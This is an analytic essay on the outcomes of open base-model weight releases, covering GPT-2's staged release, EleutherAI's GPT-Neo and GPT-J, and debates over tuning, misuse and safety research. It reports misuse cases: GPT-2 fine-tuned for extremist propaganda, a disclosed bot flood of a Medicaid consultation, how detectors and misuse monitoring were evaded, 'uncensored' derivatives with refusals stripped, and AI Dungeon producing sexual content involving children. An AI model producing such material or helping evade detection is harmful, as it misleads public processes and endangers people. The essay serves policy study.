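# What open releases of base-model weights from GPT-2 to Llama and Mistral led to

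## The prediction and what would test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and the volunteer group EleutherAI followed in 2021 with GPT-Neo and GPT-J. In 2023, the weights of Meta's Llama and of Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, reached the public.

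Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and change the model without asking permission. Some people predict that good outcomes will follow when many users have this freedom and use it for their own purposes. The prediction has a strong form and a modest form, which need different evidence.

### Base models, tuning and published weights

All four releases included base models. To train a base model, a developer feeds it a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its weights until it continues that text well. A base model has had no other training, such as training to answer questions or refuse them.

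In January 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave reporters an example of the difference between a base model and a tuned one. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, a base model, might well respond with more requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old (Kahn 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). The request could easily come from a list of similar lines, so the model continues the list. Leike told the reporter for Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, gave an answer that a child could follow, about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

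Alignment tuning is the further training that makes this difference. It makes a base model follow instructions, behave as its developer wants and refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company did this with GPT-3. Paid labelers wrote good answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. This tuning took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, but the labelers preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to that of the base GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tuning reflected the preferences of the labelers and researchers,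 with some influence from customers, and OpenAI did not claim that these matched the preferences of any broader group.

Tuning changes surprisingly few of a model's word choices. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts and checked how highly the base version ranked each word the tuned one picked. The word was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Mistral 7B and its tuned version differed about as rarely. The words that differed were mostly stylistic ("However", "Thank") or began a refusal. The measure somewhat overstates how closely the two models agree, because the base model is given the tuned model's earlier words at each step. If an answer opens with an apology, the base model will probably continue the refusal, so a few early words can determine what the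 rest is about. Still, Lin and colleagues also got base models to behave like assistants without tuning, by putting a short instruction and three sample answers before the question. On their tests, the base Mistral 7B prompted this way matched or outperformed its tuned version.

Anyone with a model's published weights can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Customers of a closed service can do this only in part, and the company can monitor them. A derivative is any model made from another by fine-tuning it, merging it with a related model or storing its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. All of these cost little compared with the original training. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million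 and $3.4 million to train, and that answering a 750-word prompt with it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Fine-tuning has become cheap as well. One method surveyed in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cut the number of values to adjust in GPT-3 by a factor of about ten thousand, with no apparent loss in performance.

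A model that anyone can download is usually called an open-weight model. "Open source" is a stricter label. Seger and colleagues point out that Llama 2 does not qualify, because Meta's licence excludes the very largest companies and restricts what people may do with the model's output. The licence does little to stop someone with bad intentions, and the developer cannot recall a model once copies are in circulation.

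### The strong claim

The boldest form of the prediction comes from an anonymous user, txrx0000, on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The user was responding in late July 2026 to an article on open weights by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The commenter is not an authority and gives no credentials or data. The comment is useful because the commenter states every step of the reasoning without hedging, so a reader can see which steps the prediction most depends on.

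People wrote the training text, so txrx0000 argues that a model that has learned from nothing else is a distillation of humanity and therefore "aligned to humanity by default". On this view, tuning the model to a company's goals or tastes can only pull it away from what people on average want. So txrx0000 concludes that developers should skip safety testing and give everyone general-purpose models without guardrails, with the sole exception of models that governments train for military use. In support, txrx0000 argues that governments already have the best models, so open release strengthens ordinary people more than it strengthens states. The other supporting argument is that each rise in intelligence during evolution has brought new forms of cooperation as well as new conflicts, with the result that people now live in luxury compared with chimpanzees.

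Two other users disagreed. One, jamilton, doubted that the training text represents humanity, because it is whatever part of the internet was easy to collect and people who write a lot count for more in it. He or she also did not accept that learning to continue someone's text gives a model that person's values. The other, stratos123, objected to the word "average", arguing that a model that imitated the average person would predict most of its training text badly. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating every kind of author and for working out from the context which kind wrote the text. Such a model can act like a decent citizen of a rich country or like Hitler. In stratos123's view, getting it to keep acting like the decent citizen in unfamiliar situations is much the same problem that alignment researchers already have.

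txrx0000 granted that a base model can imitate anyone, but held that it imitates best the people it has seen most, and those are average people. To jamilton the answer was that nobody had named a better approximation of what humanity wants. Then came the most revealing reply. People will of course use the models for good and bad ends, txrx0000 wrote, and that is the point: "Everyone's disparate actions will put us on the right path."

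Research from around that time and since partly supports each side. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis close to stratos123's, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many characters in its text and tuning then assembles an assistant from fragments of them. This is a problem for txrx0000, and also for anyone who sees a tuned model as a clean alternative, because the assistant inherits whatever values the fragments had. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports the other side. It tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments, using records from some 208,000 participants. Base models in the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families did better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The researchers also compared successive generations of Qwen and found a wider gap in newer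 models. Tuning therefore does move a model away from human behaviour, but the average effect was small (about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning), and human behaviour in these experiments includes people's errors and biases. Binz and colleagues say explicitly that likeness to people is different from alignment in the safety sense.

The last reply also changes the claim from one about a property of base models to one about their users. If each user can draw out whichever character suits their purpose, the average of the training text matters much less than what people choose to do and how much damage a few of them can cause. A record of how people use the models might settle that question, which no study of a model's internal tendencies can do.

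In the thread, stratos123 objected that hardly anyone uses base models directly, partly because the leading models get most of their programming and mathematical skill from later training on problems with checkable answers. Nobody there answered the objection. Download counts for base and tuned versions would help test it. If it holds, the situation that the strong claim describes has barely existed.

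### The modest claim and the forecasts of harm

A more cautious prediction, that open release does more good than harm whatever tuning the models have had, has far more support. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter of 24 July, prompted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. A later version of the letter has about 270, including the makers of all four releases, OpenAI, EleutherAI, Meta and Mistral. Many of the signatories sell open models, or the chips and services that people run them on, so it would be odd to treat them as neutral.

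The signatories argue by analogy with open-source software, which underlies most of the internet. They say open weights let a hospital or a small firm build on an advanced model without training one, keep prices down, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They admit "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard for others to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers have, and that many outside reviewers find flaws sooner. They never say that models are better without tuning.

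Three years earlier, Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) had made the case in more philosophical terms, against proposals to license the most capable models. Howard argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that it will be used harmlessly. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from nearly everyone and offer them a restricted service, which gives enormous power to the few who hold the original. He prefers broad access because he expects that, although some users will be "Bad Guys", most people "will use these models to create, and to protect." He adds that open source won't solve every problem. EleutherAI's 2021 case was narrower and rested on what safety researchers could learn from the weights.

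Howard's argument is stronger than txrx0000's because it doesn't depend on a theory about the values inside a base model. It does depend on well-meaning people outnumbering malicious ones, and that is enough only if the majority can prevent or repair the harm one person can do.

Seger and colleagues accept that openness has brought substantial net benefits so far, for software and for most AI, but they predict that the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models in the near future. They disagree with the signatories about the software analogy. A software flaw is usually easy to find and fix, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most machines. A flaw in a language model may have no clean fix, because researchers don't understand well how these models work internally. Safety updates also tend to remove abilities, which gives users who want those abilities a reason to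 keep the old version.

Chan and colleagues have a similar worry about the falling cost of fine-tuning. In their main example, small groups want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning does not make such groups more numerous or more eager, but it may make expert coaching cheaper for them. It also helps the police and others who want to stop them. Chan and colleagues expect it to help the attackers more, so that more groups would try. They concede that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with such an attack. They also treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability but argue only about hazard, which could grow without an increase in actual harm. They list benefits too, such as models for minority languages that no large developer would bother to serve.

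In his 2026 article for Anthropic, Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and agrees with much of the letter, but he rejects the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. He wants mandatory testing before release to settle such questions. For now, policy has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026, the White House left open models out of its voluntary pre-release review, according to sources cited in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

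Seger and colleagues were warning about models more capable than those of 2023, so both they and Howard would have predicted a good record for GPT-2, GPT-J, the early Llamas and Mistral 7B. A good record therefore does little damage to their case, although a bad one would have hurt Howard's.

### Four questions for the record

The benefit of a release should be measured by its marginal effect, the difference it made compared with what people could have done without it. Long lists of products and papers are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the same things could have come from a paid service or a closed arrangement for researchers. Good evidence would be work that needed the weights themselves, such as a version for a neglected language, a system that must run inside a hospital's own network, or an experiment that alters the model's internals. It would count against the prediction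 if most derivatives sat unused, or if closed models had served the same users equally well. Download counts alone are not enough evidence either way, because they record how often the files were fetched, and one automated system can fetch them thousands of times.

The prediction that misuse would stay small is hard to test because recorded misuse will fall short of the real amount by an unknown margin. A company that runs its own model can look at what customers ask of it, but it cannot see how people use a model on their own computers. Harmful use of such a model is recorded only if someone outside detects it, traces it to the model and publishes the finding. A short list of cases therefore supports the prediction only to the extent that people looked hard and the harm was of a kind that gets noticed.

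Large harms are more likely to be noticed. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that a first, limited disaster would alert governments. He admits that progress might be too fast for that. If he is right, years without such a disaster are real evidence about catastrophic misuse, but they reveal little about harassment, fraud or sexual images of children, where each case gets little public attention and victims may never learn what software the offender used. A scam that the offender could have run just as well with a closed chatbot is weak evidence against open release.

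When Howard and the letter's signatories say that good users offset bad ones, they mean that defenders use the same openness to prevent or repair the harm that attackers do with it. Adding up benefits and harms doesn't test this, because a thousand schools that tutor children with an open model do nothing for the victim of a scam. Seger and colleagues borrow factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that can serve as criteria: whether the attackers could have obtained the ability anyway, whether many more people joined the defence because of the release, and whether a workable fix existed and reached the people at risk. The prediction would gain support from a weakness that outsiders found through open weights and closed before anyone exploited it. An abusive derivative that stayed in use after everyone knew about it, because nobody had the means to withdraw it, would be evidence against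 the prediction. The answer may well differ between computer security and biology, because fixes spread quickly only in computer security.

Only the strong claim depends entirely on whether untuned models did better than tuned ones. A good test would compare the outcomes when similar users work with a base model and with its own tuned version. Better outcomes from the base model would support txrx0000, while worse outcomes or no difference would count against the claim. One reason to take the possibility seriously is that OpenAI warned in 2022 that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, since it also follows harmful ones. If people nearly always tune a base model before using it, the claim is untested rather than false.

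Uncensored versions, which people make so that a model seldom or never refuses, are mostly the wrong natural experiment for testing this prediction. Such a model has usually had instruction training and then lost its refusals, or had instruction training on data with the refusals removed. Its use shows what happens when people have a willing assistant without guardrails, but cannot show whether a model trained only on human text shares humanity's aims.

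## GPT-2: a feared model released in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it had decided not to publish. GPT-2 was a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from some eight million web pages, mostly ones that Reddit users had linked to and other users had liked. People mostly used the base model itself or versions fine-tuned on one kind of text, such as adventure stories or computer code, so GPT-2 is one of the few releases directly relevant to the strong claim.

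OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses that worried the company: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or faked social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. It also lists uses the company hoped for, such as writing assistants and better translation. GPT-2 was not very reliable at any of this. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects like Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But OpenAI expected fine-tuning to give users closer control over the output. For example, it trained a version on Amazon reviews that could write a review for a given product category and star rating.

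OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger ones along with the training data and training code. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer groups would have such a model at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Dario Amodei, one of the signers of the announcement, was still arguing about open weights in 2026.

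### Four sizes in nine months

In May 2019, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and said it would now publish the family in stages, from small to large, and study the effects of each release. (It first gave the sizes of the smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older writing often uses those figures.) OpenAI judged the new model much less open to misuse than the full one and thought many others could already train something similar. It also gave the larger versions to selected partners for study and published a large collection of GPT-2's outputs so that outsiders could work on detecting them.

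The 774-million-parameter version followed in August, with a template legal agreement for organisations that wanted to share unreleased models. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. In November, OpenAI published the full model, although other developers had released larger ones since August. It wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for later developers, and to help people detect GPT-2's output.

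According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as a bid for publicity that made the results harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even those who thought GPT-2 was not especially risky. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment.

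### One copy published, one withheld

OpenAI's delay could work only until someone else published an equivalent model. Two master's students at Brown University did so shortly after the August release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked with language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, other researchers' system for writing and detecting fake news, and rebuilt the training data by collecting pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had. Google provided the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

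The students gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that if they could build the model, so could many others, which meant that keeping their copy private would protect nobody. They also believed that large language models were the best available tool for spotting text written by such models. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first overlooks the difference between people who could build the model and people who would. Someone who wants to send spam is not very likely to spend weeks rebuilding a data set and find $50,000 of computing, but a finished model that runs from a web page makes both unnecessary.

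Connor Leahy, who later helped found EleutherAI, made the opposite decision and withheld his model. He had announced on Twitter that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, but he changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he also reported that his copy was much worse than he had thought. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.79 on a standard test made from Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. On another test, the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He doubted that his model could write text as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2 could, but he believed that its faults were easy to fix and that someone could save computing time by starting from it.

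The two cases suggest that copying GPT-2 was harder than the Brown students made it sound, but still too easy for withholding the model to work as a lasting policy. OpenAI's last release, the official 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, also added less because the public had already had a comparable model for more than two months.

The students' training data outlasted their model. OpenAI had not released its own collection, so the students published theirs as OpenWebText. After chatbots had become popular, Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) described a new wave of interest in the dataset.

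### Looking for misuse

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and few resources, acting out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of people who could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue a goal over years.

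To find the first two kinds, OpenAI watched public forums where people organise harassment and disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, and less by mid-May. They didn't seem to know much about machine learning. State agencies don't discuss their plans on public forums, so this method was unlikely to detect the top tier, and OpenAI acknowledged that such groups are hard to monitor.

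In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that a determined group could build its own model without waiting for a release.

Most of this finding concerns the smaller models, though people often cite it as the outcome of the whole GPT-2 release. OpenAI published it together with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which only a few partner organisations had used by then. The 774-million-parameter model had been public for less than three months. The Brown copy had been out for about as long, and a spammer would have had to know about it to use it. The finding was a fair reason to go ahead with the last stage, but it came too early to show what happens once the whole family is public. It is also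 unclear how much an absence of reports can prove.

### What the partners found

OpenAI also asked outside researchers to study the models before it released them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took this as an argument for releasing the full model, since it scored only 0.19 points higher than a model that was already public.

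That is correct about the last step, but OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already out, so every release made the next one look like a small addition. From the 355-million-parameter model to the full one, the score rose by 0.84 points, more than four times the increase OpenAI considered in November.

An earlier Cornell experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain helps put such scores in context. In one group of readers, 72% found news articles written by GPT-2 credible, while 83% said the same of real New York Times articles. The researchers wanted to imitate a disinformation team at work, so they used some of the better GPT-2 samples, selected by a person. The 72% figure therefore doesn't apply to unselected output. The experiment also measured only whether readers believed a single article, while a propagandist would need to change what people think or do.

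Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested a more specific danger. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism), and the resulting models wrote synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could do the same, though it was not evidence that any had, and propaganda was already plentiful. The experiment also showed that a developer's choices offer little protection once the weights are out. OpenAI had picked the web pages that GPT-2 learned from, but the Middlebury researchers could train it further on material of their own choosing.

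### Why 95% was not enough

Releasing GPT-2 would have been less risky if software could reliably recognise its writing, because websites could then filter it out. OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa to distinguish GPT-2's output from the human-written pages in its training data. It detected text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI published the detector but said this rate was too low for it to be used alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

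The reason is that most text on most websites comes from people. Suppose a program wrote 10,000 of a site's million posts, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of posts of each kind. It will catch 9,500 of the program's posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flagged posts will be by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, so fewer than one in ten flagged posts would be by people.

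A spammer can also make detection harder. OpenAI found that its detector's accuracy depended heavily on the model's settings for choosing words, and that it fell when someone had fine-tuned the model. Text from bigger models was harder to detect. Publishing the detector helped researchers, but it also let an attacker check each message against it before sending. For these reasons OpenAI wanted websites to combine detection with human judgement and evidence about where a text came from. The Middlebury researchers also found that automatic detection did poorly on their synthetic propaganda, though it could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

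### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test that Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, ran with GPT-2 in 2019, while OpenAI was preparing the model's final release. Weiss wanted to find out whether a program could flood a US government consultation with text that nobody would recognise as fake. He chose the consultation on Idaho's request to add work requirements to its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Federal officials had to take public comments into account, and courts had already blocked similar plans in three other states.

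Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February. He downloaded 18,896 comments that people had submitted about comparable plans in 17 states, and replaced the names of the states, cities and governors with those of Idaho. Then he fine-tuned the model on them, using another programmer's free online code. It generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of these and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. Several contained invented personal stories, and one was written as if by a social worker with 35 years of experience.

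From 26 to 30 October, a simple program on an old laptop typed the comments into the government's website one at a time. After 897 comments, something began to block the laptop's internet address, so the program sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. The 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss estimated that the operation would cost less than $100.

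He then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to tell the generated comments from the human ones. To qualify, they had to sort at least five out of six easy examples correctly, and 108 of 198 did. Each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 generated ones and 50 that other people had submitted. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised only 31% of the generated comments as a bot's work and mistook a third of the human comments for a bot's, often because of spelling mistakes or odd punctuation.

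This is limited evidence of the model's ability. Weiss had discarded about half of what he read, so the judges saw GPT-2's better work. They spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and were not officials who read such comments as part of their job. Still, an agency with thousands of comments might not read them much more slowly. Weiss also argued that software could do most of the selecting, for instance by discarding comments that lacked certain key words.

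Fake comments existed before GPT-2. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules against internet providers favouring some websites over others. According to Weiss, simple programs produced the overwhelming majority by swapping synonyms in and out of a template. Analysts could find those comments afterwards because their sentences all had the same structure. GPT-2 removed that shared structure by making each comment different, so the same method would have been much less effective.

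Weiss's experiment was not malicious use. He ended every comment with one of ten short tags so that officials could find it. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done, gave it a list and withdrew all 1,001 comments before they could affect the decision. The experiment shows that one person with ordinary skills could submit comments like these in 2019, but not whether anyone else did so without disclosing it.

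The case does, however, show how weak the monitoring was. Weiss's program had supplied most of the comments in a federal consultation, and the agency learned of it from Weiss. On 5 November, one day after Weiss owned up, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff were watching forums, which Weiss had no need to visit. Staging the release by size didn't help either, because the smallest model was good enough once a person had picked out its best output.

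Some protections did not involve the weights. Weiss recommended that agencies add CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, though he admitted that people eventually get around each new version. He also discussed sending a code to each commenter's phone or email address, which would leave a trail for investigators but end anonymous comments.

### Products and demonstrations

OpenAI also kept a list of good uses, which by late 2019 included code completion, help with grammar and writing, poetry, games, chatbots and medical question answering. Many of the entries were only demonstrations. Adam King's website Talk to Transformer let anyone type a few words and see how GPT-2 continued them. Hugging Face, then a small company that made language software, released a chatbot demo. The medical system was a prototype. These projects had some value in teaching people what a language model was,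 but nobody depended on them. Few people had a lasting use for the model in its original form, except researchers who studied the internals of the small GPT-2 to learn how it worked.

Deep TabNine was a product that suggested the next piece of code while a programmer typed, two years before GitHub offered its better-known Copilot. Codota bought TabNine within months and later took over its name. It is harder to say how much of this the release made possible. OpenAI described the tool as based on GPT-2, which could mean that its developer started from the published weights, or that he used the published design to train a new model on code. In the second case, the research paper made the tool possible, and OpenAI would have published that anyway.

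AI Dungeon is the clearest example of a project that needed the weights. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, had made a text adventure with preset actions at a hackathon in March 2019. After OpenAI released the full model, he fine-tuned it on a website's archive of choose-your-own-adventure stories. Players could then type whatever they liked, and the model would continue the story. Walton released the new version in December as a free notebook that ran on Google's computers and downloaded the five-gigabyte model for every session. He says in Game Developer that the downloads ran up more than $20,000 in bandwidth charges within a few days. He had to take the game down until volunteers set up a way for players to share the files with each other.

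The game drew 100,000 players in its first month. No company had planned such a game, and OpenAI did not yet have a service through which Walton could have rented the model. This is one of the best examples from GPT-2's history of what supporters of open release have in mind.

### What became of AI Dungeon

The same game also provides the best-documented case of GPT-2 producing harmful material after 2019. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players soon found it fluent at writing sex scenes, and that others complained when it brought up sex unprompted. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that made them very uncomfortable. In the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, players also noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

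OpenAI had not listed anything like this among the four uses it feared, though it had allowed for applications it couldn't anticipate. The case is also some evidence against the idea that a model trained on human writing is aligned to humanity by default, because some players got such text without trying to. GPT-2 may not have been the only cause, since Latitude, the company that Walton co-founded to run the game, later admitted that the stories it had used for fine-tuning included unsafe material. There was also no alignment-tuned version of the game for comparison, so the case can't show how much such tuning would have helped.

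In July 2020, AI Dungeon began using GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a paid service. Players found the writing far more inventive. The most successful product made from the open GPT-2 had moved to a closed model within eight months, as soon as a better one was available.

The move let OpenAI see what players were doing. In 2021, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found some of them prompting the game to write sexual stories about children, and it demanded immediate action. Latitude gives a different account of how this began, saying in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI itself. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, files the episode under GPT-3, so searching it for GPT-2 would miss a problem that players had reported while the game still used that model.

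One player who had found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021 and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained sexually explicit words. This figure comes from the GPT-3 period and includes stories about adults, which the game allowed, so it doesn't measure abuse. But it suggests that OpenAI's 2019 forecasts, which emphasised deception of the public, missed one of the main things people would want from an unrestricted model.

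Closed access made it possible to act on the abuse, but the enforcement also hurt many players who had done nothing wrong. Latitude had little time and released a crude filter that flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop". An automatic system banned some people by mistake, and others lost their accounts over text the model had written. Staff read private stories to satisfy OpenAI's policy until Latitude stopped the practice in August 2021. The company has since changed its main model supplier and encrypted the stories, and no person moderates private ones.

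## GPT-Neo and GPT-J: an open release made for safety research

In 2019, Connor Leahy withheld his replication of GPT-2. In July 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 without releasing its weights, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in public and release the result. The group became EleutherAI.

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the group's early members as software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server, read the discussions and volunteer for a project. The volunteers had no money for computing on this scale, so they depended on donors, including the cloud company CoreWeave and a Google programme that lends its chips to researchers. VentureBeat quotes a description of the CoreWeave deal as a simple exchange in which the company lent its hardware,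 and the group made an open GPT-3 and thanked the company very loudly.

### How close they came to GPT-3

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo in March 2021, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 with 20 billion. All were base models, and each was the largest public English GPT-type model when it came out, not counting an 11-billion-parameter model that performed worse than much smaller ones.

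None of these models was a copy of the full GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to four sizes of GPT-3 without confirming what they were, and Gao estimated them at 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. By those estimates, GPT-J was about the size of the second largest, and GPT-NeoX-20B had roughly a ninth of the parameters of the largest. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) compared their model with a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 32 tests. Theirs did better on 22, worse on four and about the same on six. GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J were both unusually good at arithmetic for their size. The researchers could not afford to run all the same tests on GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for every query.

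EleutherAI also published its training data, the Pile, which held more than 800 gigabytes from 22 sources. Outsiders could use the data and the weights to check where an ability came from, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-3. One group found that GPT-J was much better at sums that appeared often in the Pile, which suggests that some of its arithmetic was closer to memory than to calculation.

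GPT-NeoX-20B's weights were free, but generating text with the model required two of the best gaming graphics cards of the time or one professional card, and fine-tuning required much more hardware. GPT-J was far easier to run, which helps explain why both scandals that people associate with EleutherAI's models involved it rather than its larger successor.

### The argument for release

In a 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI said it took AI safety extremely seriously and presented the release as a way to improve safety.

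EleutherAI thought that the first AI capable of transforming society might be just a scaled-up version of existing language models. If so, researchers could learn about the dangerous system by studying smaller models of the same kind. They would need the weights, because interpretability research (working out what goes on inside a model) is impossible through a service that returns only text. They would also need fairly large models, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, are noticeable only in larger models.

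The timing mattered too. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of its size could not end the world. That left time to study such models safely before someone built a truly dangerous one. EleutherAI would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

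EleutherAI also argued that withholding a model would stop few of the people likely to do serious harm. It held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the research paper, which showed how simple the method was. OpenAI itself had estimated that it was at most about six months ahead of people copying its work, and companies in the United States, China and South Korea were already training comparable models. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause over 99% of the harm. Those actors have the money to train their own models, so secrecy would mainly hold back people who wanted to study the technology or defend against it.

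Finally, EleutherAI rejected the idea that delaying releases protects public debate from machine-written propaganda, since troll farms were already cheap. It compared language models to a "Photoshop for text". Society had adapted to doctored photographs without banning the software or the study of it, and the group thought society would also have to find defences against fake text.

EleutherAI's strongest argument is the one about safety research. Work on a model's internals requires the weights, and EleutherAI later built the Pythia models specifically for such research. The claim about bad actors is much weaker. The post gives no data for either of its 99% figures. The second figure is plausible for an engineered epidemic or a state's propaganda campaign, but much less so for harassment and fraud, where many people of modest means each do some damage. Like the Brown students in 2019, EleutherAI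 overlooked people who would download a model but never build one.

### Two objections and EleutherAI's reply

Critics worried that the release would speed up the race to build more powerful AI, because people trying to make models stronger could use the weights as easily as safety researchers could. EleutherAI's members answered that their models were too far behind the best ones to add much. This reply is in slight tension with the argument that the release would help safety research. A model that lags further behind is less useful for building stronger ones, but researchers may also learn less from it about the systems they worry about. EleutherAI's case depended on there being a model size that was big enough to be instructive and too small to matter for the race. That was a reasonable bet in 2021, but it gets harder to make as open models approach the leading ones.

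Black and colleagues acknowledged some risk of acceleration but argued that the benefits outweighed it. As evidence, they cited seven studies that earlier public releases had made possible, on the limits and ethics of language models. One of the seven dates from 2020, before GPT-Neo, so the list supports open release in general more than the release of EleutherAI's own models.

The other objection was misuse. Black and colleagues replied that people who oppose release never propose to stop using the models, only to keep them from others. They also considered governments and companies far more likely than "a random individual" to do harm on a large scale. They may well be right, but governments and rich companies would have had such models whether or not EleutherAI published anything, so any misuse the release added would come almost entirely from random individuals.

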